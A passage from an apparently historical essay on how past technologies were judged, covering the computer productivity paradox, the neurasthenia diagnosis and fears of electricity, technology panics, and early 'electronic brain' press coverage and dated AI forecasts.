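In July 1987 Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Prize that year, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity growth slowed further before it recovered, averaging only 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1 percent between 1950 and 1972, according to figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). The slowdown had begun before most offices had a computer, so computers can hardly have started it, but it was unclear why they had not ended it.

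Part of the answer is that computers, though visible everywhere, were still a small part of the economy's equipment, so the same arithmetic applies as in the example of the 20 percent saving. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that the stock of business computers grew by about 17 percent a year between 1987 and 1993 but earned only about 0.9 percent of national income. Software grew by about 15 percent a year and earned 0.7 percent. Multiplying each growth rate by its income share and adding the results gives a contribution of about 0.26 percentage points to annual economic growth. David accepted that this might explain why computers added little, but objected that it didn't explain the collapse of TFP growth.

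Productivity growth then revived. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson reported that American labour productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015. Stephen Oliner and Sichel, in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), credited information technology with about two-thirds of the initial improvement. Computer makers and chipmakers had become much more efficient, and other firms had bought large amounts of their increasingly cheap equipment.

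The revival seems to have been less widespread than the surge of the 1920s. The McKinsey Global Institute (2001), in *US Productivity Growth 1995–2000*, traced nearly all of the acceleration to six sectors, including retail and wholesale trade, where competitors were copying Walmart's methods. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002), Kevin Stiroh found a broader improvement, although it was strongest in industries that had already invested heavily in information technology.

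In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), John Fernald dated the productivity slowdown to a few years before the 2008 financial crisis, too early for the crisis to have caused it. He found the slowdown concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it intensively, and concluded that an exceptional decade had ended and growth had returned to normal.

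### Three explanations for a modest record

Economists have explained the weak figures in three ways. Some think that statisticians missed real gains. They certainly missed some. Until 1999 the American national accounts treated most business software as a running cost instead of an investment, and correcting this raised measured growth. Free internet services also have no price for statisticians to record. But the errors would have to be enormous to explain the slowdown after 2004. Syverson calculated that the slowdown had reduced US output by about $3 trillion a year by 2015, far more than existing estimates of the value of free digital services to their users. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of other countries, whether or not they used much information technology.

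David favoured a second explanation, that firms were slow to reorganise. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found good evidence for it in *Computing Productivity* (2003), a study of 527 large American firms. Over one year, firms that invested in computers gained about what they would have gained from any other equipment. Over five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large, which makes sense if managers needed time to change how people worked. Well-managed firms may have bought more computers, but that would not easily explain why the gains grew with time.

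New firms may have done much of the reorganising, as new plants did in the 1920s. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, calculate that by 1998 firms that had first hired workers in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of American payroll jobs. Many of these firms would have started even without computers, so the figure doesn't measure how much of that share was due to computers.

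The economist Robert Gordon holds the third view, that computers were less important than electricity. Electric light, refrigerators and lifts changed daily life in ways that faster office machines could not. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he argued that the revival was almost absent outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, which left 88 percent of the economy untouched. Later evidence of gains in retail and wholesale trade weakened that claim, but his broader case grew stronger as the revival faded. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimated that TFP grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, about 1 percent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4 percent in the following decade.

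Gordon's totals for 1920 to 1970 do not isolate electricity, because they also include the benefits of cars, chemicals and mass education. Nicholas Crafts tried to compare the technologies separately in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002). He estimated that information technology contributed more to growth before 1995 than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity had. He blamed the paradox mainly on unrealistic expectations. Gordon and Crafts could both be right, since computing could match electricity's early contribution and still run out of large improvements sooner.

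### Late, smaller, and for whom

The promise that electricity would transform factories came true late. The promise for computers came partly true, also late, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade. David and Wright, by contrast, think an era of high growth began in the 1920s and continued into the 1970s. In 2000, David thought computing might well bring "a strong resurgence", but he did not guarantee one or set a date. The revival supports his view, but the slowdown that followed cannot refute it because he gave no date.

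This makes a flat productivity record hard to interpret while a technology is still spreading. In 1910, the national figures could have been the same whether electricity was about to transform manufacturing or never would. Reports from individual factories were more informative, since some owners had already found much larger gains than cheap power could explain.

Even accurate figures for output per hour would not show who benefited. If a factory produces 10 percent more with the same workers, the owner can raise wages, lower prices or keep the profit, and the productivity figure is the same in each case. Esposito and Zhang point out that the gains from the first industrial revolution did not reach workers evenly or arrive with the first machines. American factory workers did earn much more after 1920, but mass immigration had just ended, so employers staffing new electric plants had to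 compete for fewer people.

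## Medical case records: neurasthenia and the fear that electrical life overstrained the nerves

In the late nineteenth century, American doctors warned that modern life was making their countrymen ill. Their main evidence was their own patients, because nobody kept records of nervous health comparable to the factory records that let economists roughly date the gains from electric motors.

The best-known warning came from George Beard, a New York neurologist. In 1869 he gave the name *neurasthenia*, from Greek words for a lack of nerve strength, to a state of exhaustion in which doctors could find no damage to the body. Over the next twelve years he developed a theory of why so many Americans seemed to have it.

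### A limited supply of nerve force

In *American Nervousness* (1881), Beard defined nervousness as a shortage of "nerve-force". He blamed modern civilisation, which he distinguished from ancient civilisation by five features: steam power, the periodical press, the telegraph, the sciences and the mental activity of women. He thought dry air, extremes of temperature and bad habits could make nervousness worse but could not cause it on their own. Because he believed nervousness "must arise inevitably" under modern civilisation, his theory predicted nervousness in other countries as well as explaining his patients' complaints.

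Beard assumed that each person had a limited supply of this force and used it up by thinking, worrying and hurrying. Anyone who used it faster than the body could replace it would fall ill, usually in the weakest organ. He compared the nervous system to Edison's electric light. A generator can power only so many lamps, and adding more makes the weakest dim or go out. He thought modern civilisation kept adding demands on the nerves in the same way. Other doctors used financial comparisons. Gosling's (1976) history of the diagnosis, *American Nervousness*, quotes one who in 1883 likened the patient to a bank with dangerously low reserves.

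Beard knew Edison and had worked with him in the 1870s on electrical effects at a distance. But he published the comparison a year before Edison opened the Pearl Street power station, when hardly anyone had electric light at home. Only one of his five causes, the telegraph, was electrical. The comparison made the theory sound better established than it was, because doctors could not measure nerve force the way engineers could measure current.

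Beard also prescribed electricity as a treatment. He and Alphonso Rockwell wrote a textbook on its medical uses, which had grown to 698 pages by 1871, according to the profile *George M. Beard, M.D*. For nervous complaints, they recommended placing electrodes on the patient's head, such as one on each temple. Soth explains in *When civilisation made people sick* that the treatment was based on the idea that a neurasthenic was like a spent battery, which a doctor could recharge. Gosling found that Beard later came to believe electricity worked mainly through its psychological effect. If that view was right, his patients' recoveries were not evidence that they had lacked nerve force.

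### What the patients could not show

In April 1878 Beard described his patients' symptoms to the New York Academy of Medicine in a paper called *Certain Symptoms of Nervous Exhaustion*. They included a tender scalp, itching, dry hair, moist eyes, sweaty hands, constipation, ticklishness, sleeplessness and a feeling of being about to die. Opposite symptoms could support the same diagnosis. The pulse was usually fast but occasionally very slow, and some patients could not tolerate any alcohol while others could drink very large amounts. In his 1880 book, *A Practical Treatise on Nervous Exhaustion (Neurasthenia)*, he counted sick headaches as a symptom but warned that their sudden disappearance might also be a bad sign.

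By 1881 the list of signs of national nervousness was so long that a doctor could find neurasthenia in almost anyone. It included premature baldness, tooth decay, American humour and the "unprecedented beauty" of American women.

To show that the illness was increasing, Beard needed to know how common it had been before. He told the Academy that it had developed mainly in the previous fifty years, but also that it had almost no medical literature. If earlier doctors had not described it, he could not know how many of their patients had suffered from it. A city might have had 1,000 exhausted people in both 1860 and 1880. If its doctors recognised 20 of them in 1860 and 300 in 1880, because they had by then heard of neurasthenia, their records would show a fifteenfold increase although no more people were ill.

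Beard's argument from ancient history had the same fault. In an extract posted online as *American Nervousness* (2013), he argues that the Greeks were civilised but not nervous, and that their language had no word for the condition. The lack of a word doesn't show that the Greeks lacked the condition, since English had no word for neurasthenia until doctors coined one from Greek.

Beard's patients were also an unusual group. He said that cases of nervous exhaustion tended to "drift" towards doctors who used electricity, as he did. Treatment took many visits, so he mostly saw people who could afford them. He supposed that many of the ladies of Fifth Avenue would have tender spines if examined, but he did not report examining them. Even a real survey would have needed a comparison with women of the same age elsewhere.

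Without such a comparison, he could not show that modern civilisation was the cause. Nearly all his patients used the railway and read newspapers, but so did their healthy neighbours. He did compare regions. Gosling reports that he found less nervousness in the South and attributed this to Southerners' attachment to tradition. But the South also had a different climate and probably fewer specialists looking for neurasthenia.

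Beard's evidence that electricity cured people was also weak, because many of the symptoms came and went on their own. In the 1878 paper he retold another doctor's case of a man whose hands swelled painfully whenever he washed them, and who recovered within a week without treatment. He also described a woman whom the best specialists had failed to help, and who improved after an unqualified practitioner told her to drink plenty of claret. Beard thought hay fever was a nervous disease and predicted that electricity, strychnine and arsenic would relieve it. A year later he reported success, but hay fever subsides every year when the pollen season ends, and he described no untreated patients for comparison.

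The complaint also predated the telegraph by a century. In 1733 the physician George Cheyne claimed in *The English Malady* that nervous disorders were especially English and more common than ever before. Beard might have answered that Cheyne saw a milder illness, but neither man had figures that could settle the question.

### Brain-workers, wives and Americans

Beard and his colleagues thought that neurasthenia mostly afflicted "brain-workers", the professional and business people of the large cities. According to Gosling, they believed that manual labourers were fairly safe because muscular work kept the emotions in check, and that the wives of brain-workers were in even more danger than their husbands. The diagnosis was flattering as well as frightening, because doctors attributed the illness to belonging to the most advanced class of the most advanced nation.

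Some doctors at the time, who thought every real illness had a physical cause, accused nerve specialists of making exhaustion fashionable. They complained that patients sought a diagnosis of neurasthenia as proof that they worked with their brains. Drug companies also stood to profit from the diagnosis. WHYY's *‘Americanitis’ and the perils of life in the fast lane* describes the booklets they published so readers could diagnose themselves and then buy a remedy.

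The theory could seriously harm women, because it counted their own thinking among the causes of neurasthenia. The Philadelphia neurologist Silas Weir Mitchell prescribed a "rest cure" of bed, heavy feeding and isolation. In 1887 he sent the writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman home with instructions to live as domestic a life as possible and never touch a pen again. She later wrote that this brought her close to complete mental ruin, and that she recovered when she went back to work. Her account is a single case and cannot prove that the cure generally did harm. Beard's cases likewise could not prove that his treatment helped.

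In *Death of Neurasthenia and Its Psychological Reincarnation* (2001), Ruth Taylor used the records of a London neurological hospital from 1870 to 1932 to show that neurasthenia was not just a disease of the rich. It accounted for between 6 and 11 percent of discharges in the years when the diagnosis was popular, and between a third and a half of the patients were men. A charitable hospital in London and a private practice in New York would attract different patients, so the social profile of the disease depended heavily on where the doctor worked.

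Beard predicted that nervousness would spread as Europe became "Americanized". The diagnosis spread, but it is less clear whether the illness did. The Spectator, reviewing his book in September 1881, remarked that nervousness was already very familiar in Britain and Germany. Russian psychiatrists took up the diagnosis in the 1880s, and some connected it with the upheaval that followed the end of serfdom. Doctors in Japan and China adopted it around the turn of the century. Russia and China had far fewer railways and telegraph lines for their size than the United States. If neurasthenia was common there too, Beard's five causes look less important. But the number of diagnoses in a country is a poor guide to how many people there were ill.

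### How neurasthenia became other illnesses

Doctors gradually divided neurasthenia into narrower conditions. In 1895 Sigmund Freud proposed treating anxiety neurosis as a separate illness. British army doctors still diagnosed neurasthenia in the First World War, more often in officers than in ordinary soldiers. Over the following decades, psychiatrists increasingly diagnosed anxiety or depression instead. The American Psychiatric Association listed "neurasthenic neurosis" in its 1968 manual and removed it in 1980. Chinese psychiatrists retained neurasthenia in their 2001 manual. The World Health Organization kept it in the tenth edition of its International Classification of Diseases but dropped it as a separate diagnosis from the eleventh, which took effect in 2022.

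In the doctors' defense, their patients were really suffering. Taylor concluded that neurasthenia persisted after doctors reclassified it under psychological names. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman reported in *Neurasthenia and Depression* (1982) that 87 of 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia at a hospital in Hunan, China, met American criteria for major depression. Some of Beard's patients probably had depression or anxiety too, and others may have had physical illnesses that doctors of the time could not detect.

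This reply supports the patients' complaints but not Beard's explanation of them. People can be exhausted without having used up a store of nerve force, and physiologists have never found such a store, so that part of his theory was false. His forecast that modern civilisation would bring nervousness everywhere is too vague to test, because he gave no date and almost any complaint would have counted as a success. Doctors diagnosed neurasthenia less often as telephones, radios and electric light became more common, but this is weak evidence against him because it mostly reflects what doctors chose to call their patients' illnesses.

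### Shocks, glare and overhead wires

Fears of electricity itself were easier to check, because coroners could count the deaths it caused. In October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, died among the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a lunchtime crowd. He had touched a wire that should have carried a harmless current but was touching a high-voltage lighting line elsewhere. The next month Edison, who sold low-voltage direct current, argued in the *North American Review* that his competitors' high-voltage alternating current was too dangerous for cities.

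George Westinghouse, the best known of those competitors, replied in the same magazine with figures for accidental deaths in New York in 1888. Streetcars had killed 64 people, omnibuses and wagons 55, lighting gas 23, and electric current 5. He had as strong a commercial motive as Edison, and his comparison was misleading because far more New Yorkers used gas than electricity. Electricity might have been more dangerous than gas for each household supplied. The figures do show that electricity killed people, but far fewer than street traffic did.

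Householders also had reason to worry about shocks and fires. Early wiring was often badly insulated, and a loose connection or an overloaded wire could set fire to the wood around it. When workmen wired the White House in 1891, President Benjamin Harrison and his family were afraid to touch the switches and left them to the staff, according to the electrician Irwin Hoover. The family had no easy way to tell good wiring from bad. Insurers and engineers produced a National Electrical Code in 1897, and better insulation, fuses and earthing later made homes much safer. But some risk remains, and the National Fire Protection Association estimates that home fires caused by electrical faults killed more than 400 Americans a year in the late 2010s.

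Other fears came from treating electricity as if it were gas. In a comic memoir of 1933, James Thurber recalled a grandmother who believed electricity leaked invisibly from empty sockets. Gas from an open tap can fill a room and kill the people in it, but current needs a path to flow along, so an empty socket is harmless unless someone puts a finger or metal into it.

Whether electric light could harm the eyes depended on the lamp. The first electric street lamps were arc lamps, which produced a fierce white light by passing a current across a gap between two carbon rods. The Marginalian (2013), drawing on Ernest Freeberg's history *The Age of Edison*, describes women who put up umbrellas against the glare and a witness who thought it made people look like ghosts. Lighting companies had to hang the lamps 20 to 50 feet above the street. Like a welding arc, a bare arc lamp also gives off enough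 ultraviolet light to inflame the eyes of someone working close to it. The bulbs later used in homes gave off very little, so the fear was reasonable for an arc-lamp worker but not for someone reading beside a shaded bulb.

### Orben's cycle of panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben suggests why such alarms recur. One of her main examples is radio. Americans owned about 6,000 sets in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston claimed that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. People soon forgot about radio addiction, but later had similar worries about comic books, television, video games and social media.

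Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People first blame a new technology for a wider problem, such as youth violence, because they assume that technology drives social change. Politicians then gain attention by promising to act, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start with the crude question of whether the new device harms children. They only later study which children are affected and by what uses. By the time they have better answers, the public has moved on to another technology, and the next group of researchers starts over.

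Neurasthenia only partly fits Orben's account of panics over new technology. As in that account, Beard blamed machines for a wide range of troubles, and his successors started again with each new device. But Beard's colleagues worried most about professional men like themselves, whereas Orben says that such panics usually concern people with little power, such as children or immigrants, and that the critics regard themselves as immune.

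Her examples are also all technologies that caused alarm, so, like a list of failed predictions, they cannot show how often new technologies cause a panic. The word "panic" also suggests that the fear is mistaken, though New Yorkers were right to fear the overhead wires in 1889.

Orben complains that research arrives too late to guide policy, whether or not the fears are justified. She and J. Nathan Matias later argued in *Science* that this slowness prevents governments from holding technology companies to account, according to the University of Cambridge. Some of her readers instead take the cycle as a reason to dismiss present worries. The technology think tank ITIF introduced its 2020 interview with her, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben*, by mocking "generations of fear mongers" who had blamed everything from bicycles to email.

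The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones have harmed teenagers, rejects the comparison with earlier panics. He cites surveys and hospital records that show teenage depression and self-harm rising in the early 2010s. Other researchers, including Orben, doubt that the evidence shows that phones are the main cause. But Haidt has measurements from before and after smartphones became common, while Beard had no such measurements for the telegraph.

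## Press archives and dated forecasts: the "electronic brain" of the 1940s to 1960s

In 1946 American journalists explained a new electrical machine by calling it a brain, reversing George Beard's 1881 comparison of the nervous system to an electric lighting circuit. Few of their readers had seen a computer, so articles and broadcasts were nearly their only sources, and much of that material survives. Several researchers who programmed the early machines also published dated forecasts. These records make the promise of a thinking machine easier to check than most promises about electricity.

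### What reporters saw in Philadelphia

The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables for its guns. About 100 people, mostly women with college degrees, were calculating these tables on desk calculators. Engineers finished the machine in November 1945, three months after Japan surrendered, and its first job was a secret calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In *ENIAC*, the computer scientist Dianne Martin (1995) describes how the mathematician Arthur Burks demonstrated the machine to reporters the following February. It added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then calculated the path of a shell that would need 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC took 20 seconds to do this calculation, which would have taken a person about three days.

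That was an enormous gain in arithmetic speed, but people still had to set up each new problem on ENIAC by replugging cables and resetting switches, which could take days.

The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced the next day that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" at the university "Thinks Faster than Einstein". John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* that the machine did not replace original thought, and the War Department issued a similar caution. That October, Mauchly wrote to a school pupil that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", so the country would need more trained mathematicians. But the engineers had wanted a dramatic press conference. Prominent scientists had called ENIAC a waste of money, and the university hoped for public funds to build its successor.

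Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She mainly coded the headlines, noting the nouns they used for the machine and the qualities and actions they attributed to it. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the qualities were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious.

She does not report how many headlines fell into each category. Of the 36 examples she prints, she lists eight under "brain", five under "robot" and eleven under "calculator or computer", while the rest stress the machine's speed and intelligence or compare it to a person. Because she chose the examples, the counts don't measure how often each kind of headline appeared, but they show that plain descriptions were common too. Her clippings came from the papers of Mauchly and another computer inventor, John Atanasoff, in the records of a lawsuit, and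 inventors may not keep a fair sample of their press.

Martin argues that such headlines shaped opinion for decades. She cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a "significant number" of people agreed, for example, that there was no limit to what these machines could do. But nobody had surveyed the public before the headlines appeared, so she cannot show that the headlines changed anyone's mind. The 1981 survey, which Morrison (1983) reported in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, only partly fits her argument. Its Australian respondents worried most about jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers might have over their lives. Awe may have given way to more specific complaints since the American survey of 1963, or Australians may just have differed from Americans.

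### Scientists who liked the word

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and an organiser of the new Association for Computing Machinery, wrote the first popular book on computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949). He wrote that the machines resembled a brain "made of hardware and wire" (quoted in Infostory's *This Day In Information*, 2010). His example does not fit Martin's account, in which journalists exaggerated and computer scientists tried to correct them.

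Berkeley's claim was less extravagant than his title. According to *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, his definition of a mechanical brain covered any machine that handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Every computer meets that definition, as did Simon, a device his readers could build at home from relays, two light bulbs and paper tape readers. He also forecast machine translation, speech recognition and automated psychotherapy, all of which now exist. In the magazine's paraphrase, he expected computers to match the brain "quickly" and "eventually" to outstrip it, but that wording is too vague to judge whether his timing was right.

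In January 1950 *Time* put Harvard's Mark III computer on its cover for a story called "The Thinking Machine". The cover showed the computer as a naval officer, with a caption about whether man could build a superman. The Navy had ordered the Mark III for ballistic calculations much like ENIAC's.

British radio is a useful check on the American press because the BBC had no commercial rivals and invited scientists to speak for themselves. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) examines BBC scripts from 1946 to 1956. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, announced that the National Physical Laboratory would build a computer corresponding to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones. For example, he said, it could do one thing if a result was greater than seven and another if it was not. A month later the mathematician Douglas Hartree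 objected to the phrase "electronic brain" because a programmer had to work out every possible course in advance.

Alan Turing answered this objection on air in May 1951. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but pointed out that they may not know what their orders will lead to. He argued that if the brain was a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Jones found that most speakers from mathematics and physics treated computers as calculators, while those who studied living brains were more willing to compare computers to brains. Turing, a mathematician, and Geoffrey Jefferson, a sceptical neurosurgeon, were exceptions.

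In February 1948 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, one of the enthusiasts, told listeners he planned to build a mechanical tortoise that would moan in cold, damp weather, hide from loud noises and give intruders electric shocks. He started work a few weeks later. The tortoises he built steered towards a light, turned away when they got close, and shuffled back and forth to get round obstacles. That was remarkable for such simple machines, but far less than he had promised.

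For *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017), Natale and Ballatore searched *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* up to 1975 and closely read about 100 articles from each. They found researchers comparing brains with computers and treating current failures as problems that would soon be solved, but they also found sceptics from the start. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would fill a skyscraper and need Niagara to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore chose the articles for their relevance, so they cannot say what share of all writing on computers was optimistic.

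### UNIVAC on election night

On 4 November 1952 CBS used UNIVAC, a computer made by Remington Rand, to forecast the presidential election from early returns. The machine had more than 5,000 tubes and stored data as sound waves in tanks of mercury, according to WRVO (2012). It was in Philadelphia, but Charles Collingwood, standing beside a teletype machine, told viewers that it was "sitting there in his corner humming away".

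At about half past eight, with only a small part of the vote counted, UNIVAC's program predicted 438 electoral votes for Dwight Eisenhower and 93 for Adlai Stevenson. The polls had pointed to a close race, so the engineers distrusted the result, and viewers did not hear about the landslide forecast for about two hours. Eisenhower won by 442 to 89.

People have retold this ever since as a machine's victory over human experts, partly because Remington Rand publicised it that way, according to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952*. The journalism scholar Ira Chinoy called this version "cartoon-like" in an interview with the University of Maryland. *Battle of the Brains* (Chinoy, 2010) argues that forecasting from early returns was an old newspaper practice, that people still did most of the analysis that night, and that the broadcasters and manufacturers used computers largely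 to attract attention. UNIVAC's forecast was excellent, but one election cannot show how reliable the method was.

Within a few years the computer industry was campaigning against the "electronic brain" image that had brought it so much publicity. In Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood describes finding boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives. Office clerks feared that an electronic brain would take their jobs, so manufacturers, who wanted to sell computers to offices, launched a public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. The metaphor also made customers expect too much. Salesmen had promised machines that could take over all kinds of business tasks, but in the 1950s most computers did little more than payroll and similar routine work.

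Yood suggests that the brain image may have been the main reason computers were slow to reach their potential. His other explanations seem stronger, because the machines were weak and programmers found it hard to reproduce even routine business decisions. Martin thinks excitement about ENIAC instead helped computers spread. Neither measured how the image affected sales.

### Sixty Russian sentences

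In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated computer translation from Russian at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English within seconds. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Code numbers attached to the words determined when the program checked a neighbouring word to choose between two meanings, and when it reversed the order of a pair. The organisers had chosen the sixty or so sentences to suit the vocabulary and the rules.

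Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact in five years, perhaps three.

American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade. The government then asked a committee of scientists and linguists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whether the money had been well spent. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found that human translators were cheaper and that the country had no shortage of them. In one test it cited, people reading unedited machine translations worked 21 percent more slowly than those reading human ones, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

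That was a fair verdict on Dostert's forecast, but it was also a partly self-fulfilling forecast, because American agencies cut their funding after reading it. In 1977 a program from the University of Montreal began translating Canada's weather bulletins into French. It succeeded in a narrow field with a small vocabulary and predictable sentences, much as Dostert had imagined, but almost twenty years after his deadline.

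### The forecasts and their dates

Turing made two predictions in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and people often treat them as one. The first was about a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

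In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a program had passed the Turing test, after it convinced 10 of 30 judges. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which each questioner talked to a person and a program at once for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, questioners picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction they picked it 36 percent of the time, so they were right in 64 percent of games, which still meets Turing's condition. They were right 77 percent of the time against ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

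Turing's predicted date was therefore about 25 years too early. He also thought a billion binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes, would be enough. Meta's Llama 3.1, which also passed, takes up about 800 gigabytes in its standard form, more than 6,000 times as much.

In a lecture published in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted four developments within ten years. A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements" about them.

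By the deadline, the best chess program, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), played like an ordinary club member. Natale and Ballatore date the breakthrough to 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Deep Blue lost that match and did not beat him in one until 1997. It never held the title, because the championship was not open to computers.

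The word "important" makes the prediction about mathematics harder to judge. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had chosen the problem. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, settled one of the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, and proof-checking software confirmed the argument. AI companies have since announced larger results, but outside mathematicians need to check them before they count toward the prediction.

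Music is harder still to judge. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook an imitation of Bach by David Cope's composing program for a piece by Bach. In 2025 the streaming company Deezer reported that 97 percent of people in a survey it had commissioned could not tell songs made by AI from songs made by people. The survey was not independent, and failing to tell the songs apart does not mean that listeners thought they were good.

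Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes this with 1985 in place of "within twenty years", which is a fair reading. The word "capable" limits the prediction to what machines could do, and employers might still have found people cheaper.

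| Forecast | Date given | What happened | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: questioners are right at most 70% of the time | About 2000 | Late: 2025 in a controlled test | Language model trained on vast amounts of text |
| Turing, 1950: people can speak of machines thinking without contradiction | 2000 | Not by 2000, and people still dispute it | None |
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 1957 to 1959 | Late: weather bulletins in 1977, everyday text from the 2000s | Hand-written rules, then statistics and neural networks |
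| Simon and Newell, 1958: chess champion | 1968 | Late: beat the champion in 1997 | Fast search on special hardware |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: important new theorem | 1968 | Late: 1996 on a generous reading | Automated search, later language models with proof checkers |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: music that critics value | 1968 | Arguable since the 1990s | Recombining existing music, later neural networks |
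| Simon and Newell, 1958: most psychological theories as programs | 1968 | False for "most", though such models are common | Computer simulation |
| Simon, 1965: any work a man can do | 1985 | Has not occurred | None |

Choosing only famous forecasts exaggerates how badly forecasters did. In 1964 the British road engineer William Glanville wrote in *New Scientist* that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. If he meant the traffic lights, his forecast came true well before his deadline, since computers were timing the lights in parts of London and Glasgow by the end of the 1960s. A later section covers collections that score many such forecasts.

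### Why chess was a poor guide to language

Simon and Newell had reason to be confident. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the program searched for a proof in a tree whose branches were sequences of permitted steps, and used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches.

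Chess has the same structure. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means considering about 810,000 sequences. A faster computer can look further ahead and usually plays better, so for decades engineers could improve chess programs largely by building faster machines.

Unlike a game such as chess, translation has no list of legal moves for a program to search. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had once worked on machine translation, gave the example of a boy who finds his toy box, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammar rules don't contain that fact, and a program would need countless others like it, without which faster search could not help.

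Researchers made a similar mistake about vision. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned a summer project in which students would build a significant part of a visual system. Programs did not match people at labelling photographs until about 2015, and then only on particular tests. Forecasters had judged how hard a task would be for a computer by how hard it was for them. Vision seemed easy because people recognise a chair without effort, though they cannot describe how they do it, while chess seemed hard because people have to concentrate on it, although its rules fit on a page.

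Newell, Shaw and Simon expected success in one field to carry over to others. They wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. But Deep Blue could only play chess. Their General Problem Solver, which extended the Logic Theorist's methods to other problems, proved disappointing. Language models later learned much of the knowledge these programs lacked from examples of text, instead of from rules that programmers wrote. Turing had come closer to this in 1950, when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

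### What the clippings leave out

Press archives can date a claim and show whether anyone objected to it at the time. Hartree, for example, wrote to *The Times* of London in November 1946 to complain about the headline "An Electronic Brain", and the paper printed his letter under the words "A Misleading Term". The paper still ran the headline "The Mechanical Brain" in June 1949.

Readers' beliefs are much harder to learn from an archive. *Fortune*'s editors evidently thought the question in Burck's (1964) *Will the computer outwit man?* would interest businessmen, but we cannot tell from the headline how many of them would have answered yes. The psychologist George Miller (1966) observed in *Thinking machines* that books and articles about minds and machines were multiplying as the machines grew more complex, but readers may have wanted them out of fear, curiosity or scepticism. Radio scripts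 have the same limitation, and many of the BBC talks were broadcast on the Third Programme, which attracted about 1 percent of the BBC's radio audience in 1949.

Archives also preserve forecasts that are rarely quoted. In 1961 Dause Bibby, the president of Remington Rand, told a computer conference that the United States would have 10,000 to 15,000 computers in use in five years. Later counts put the number well above 20,000 by 1966, so his forecast was too low.

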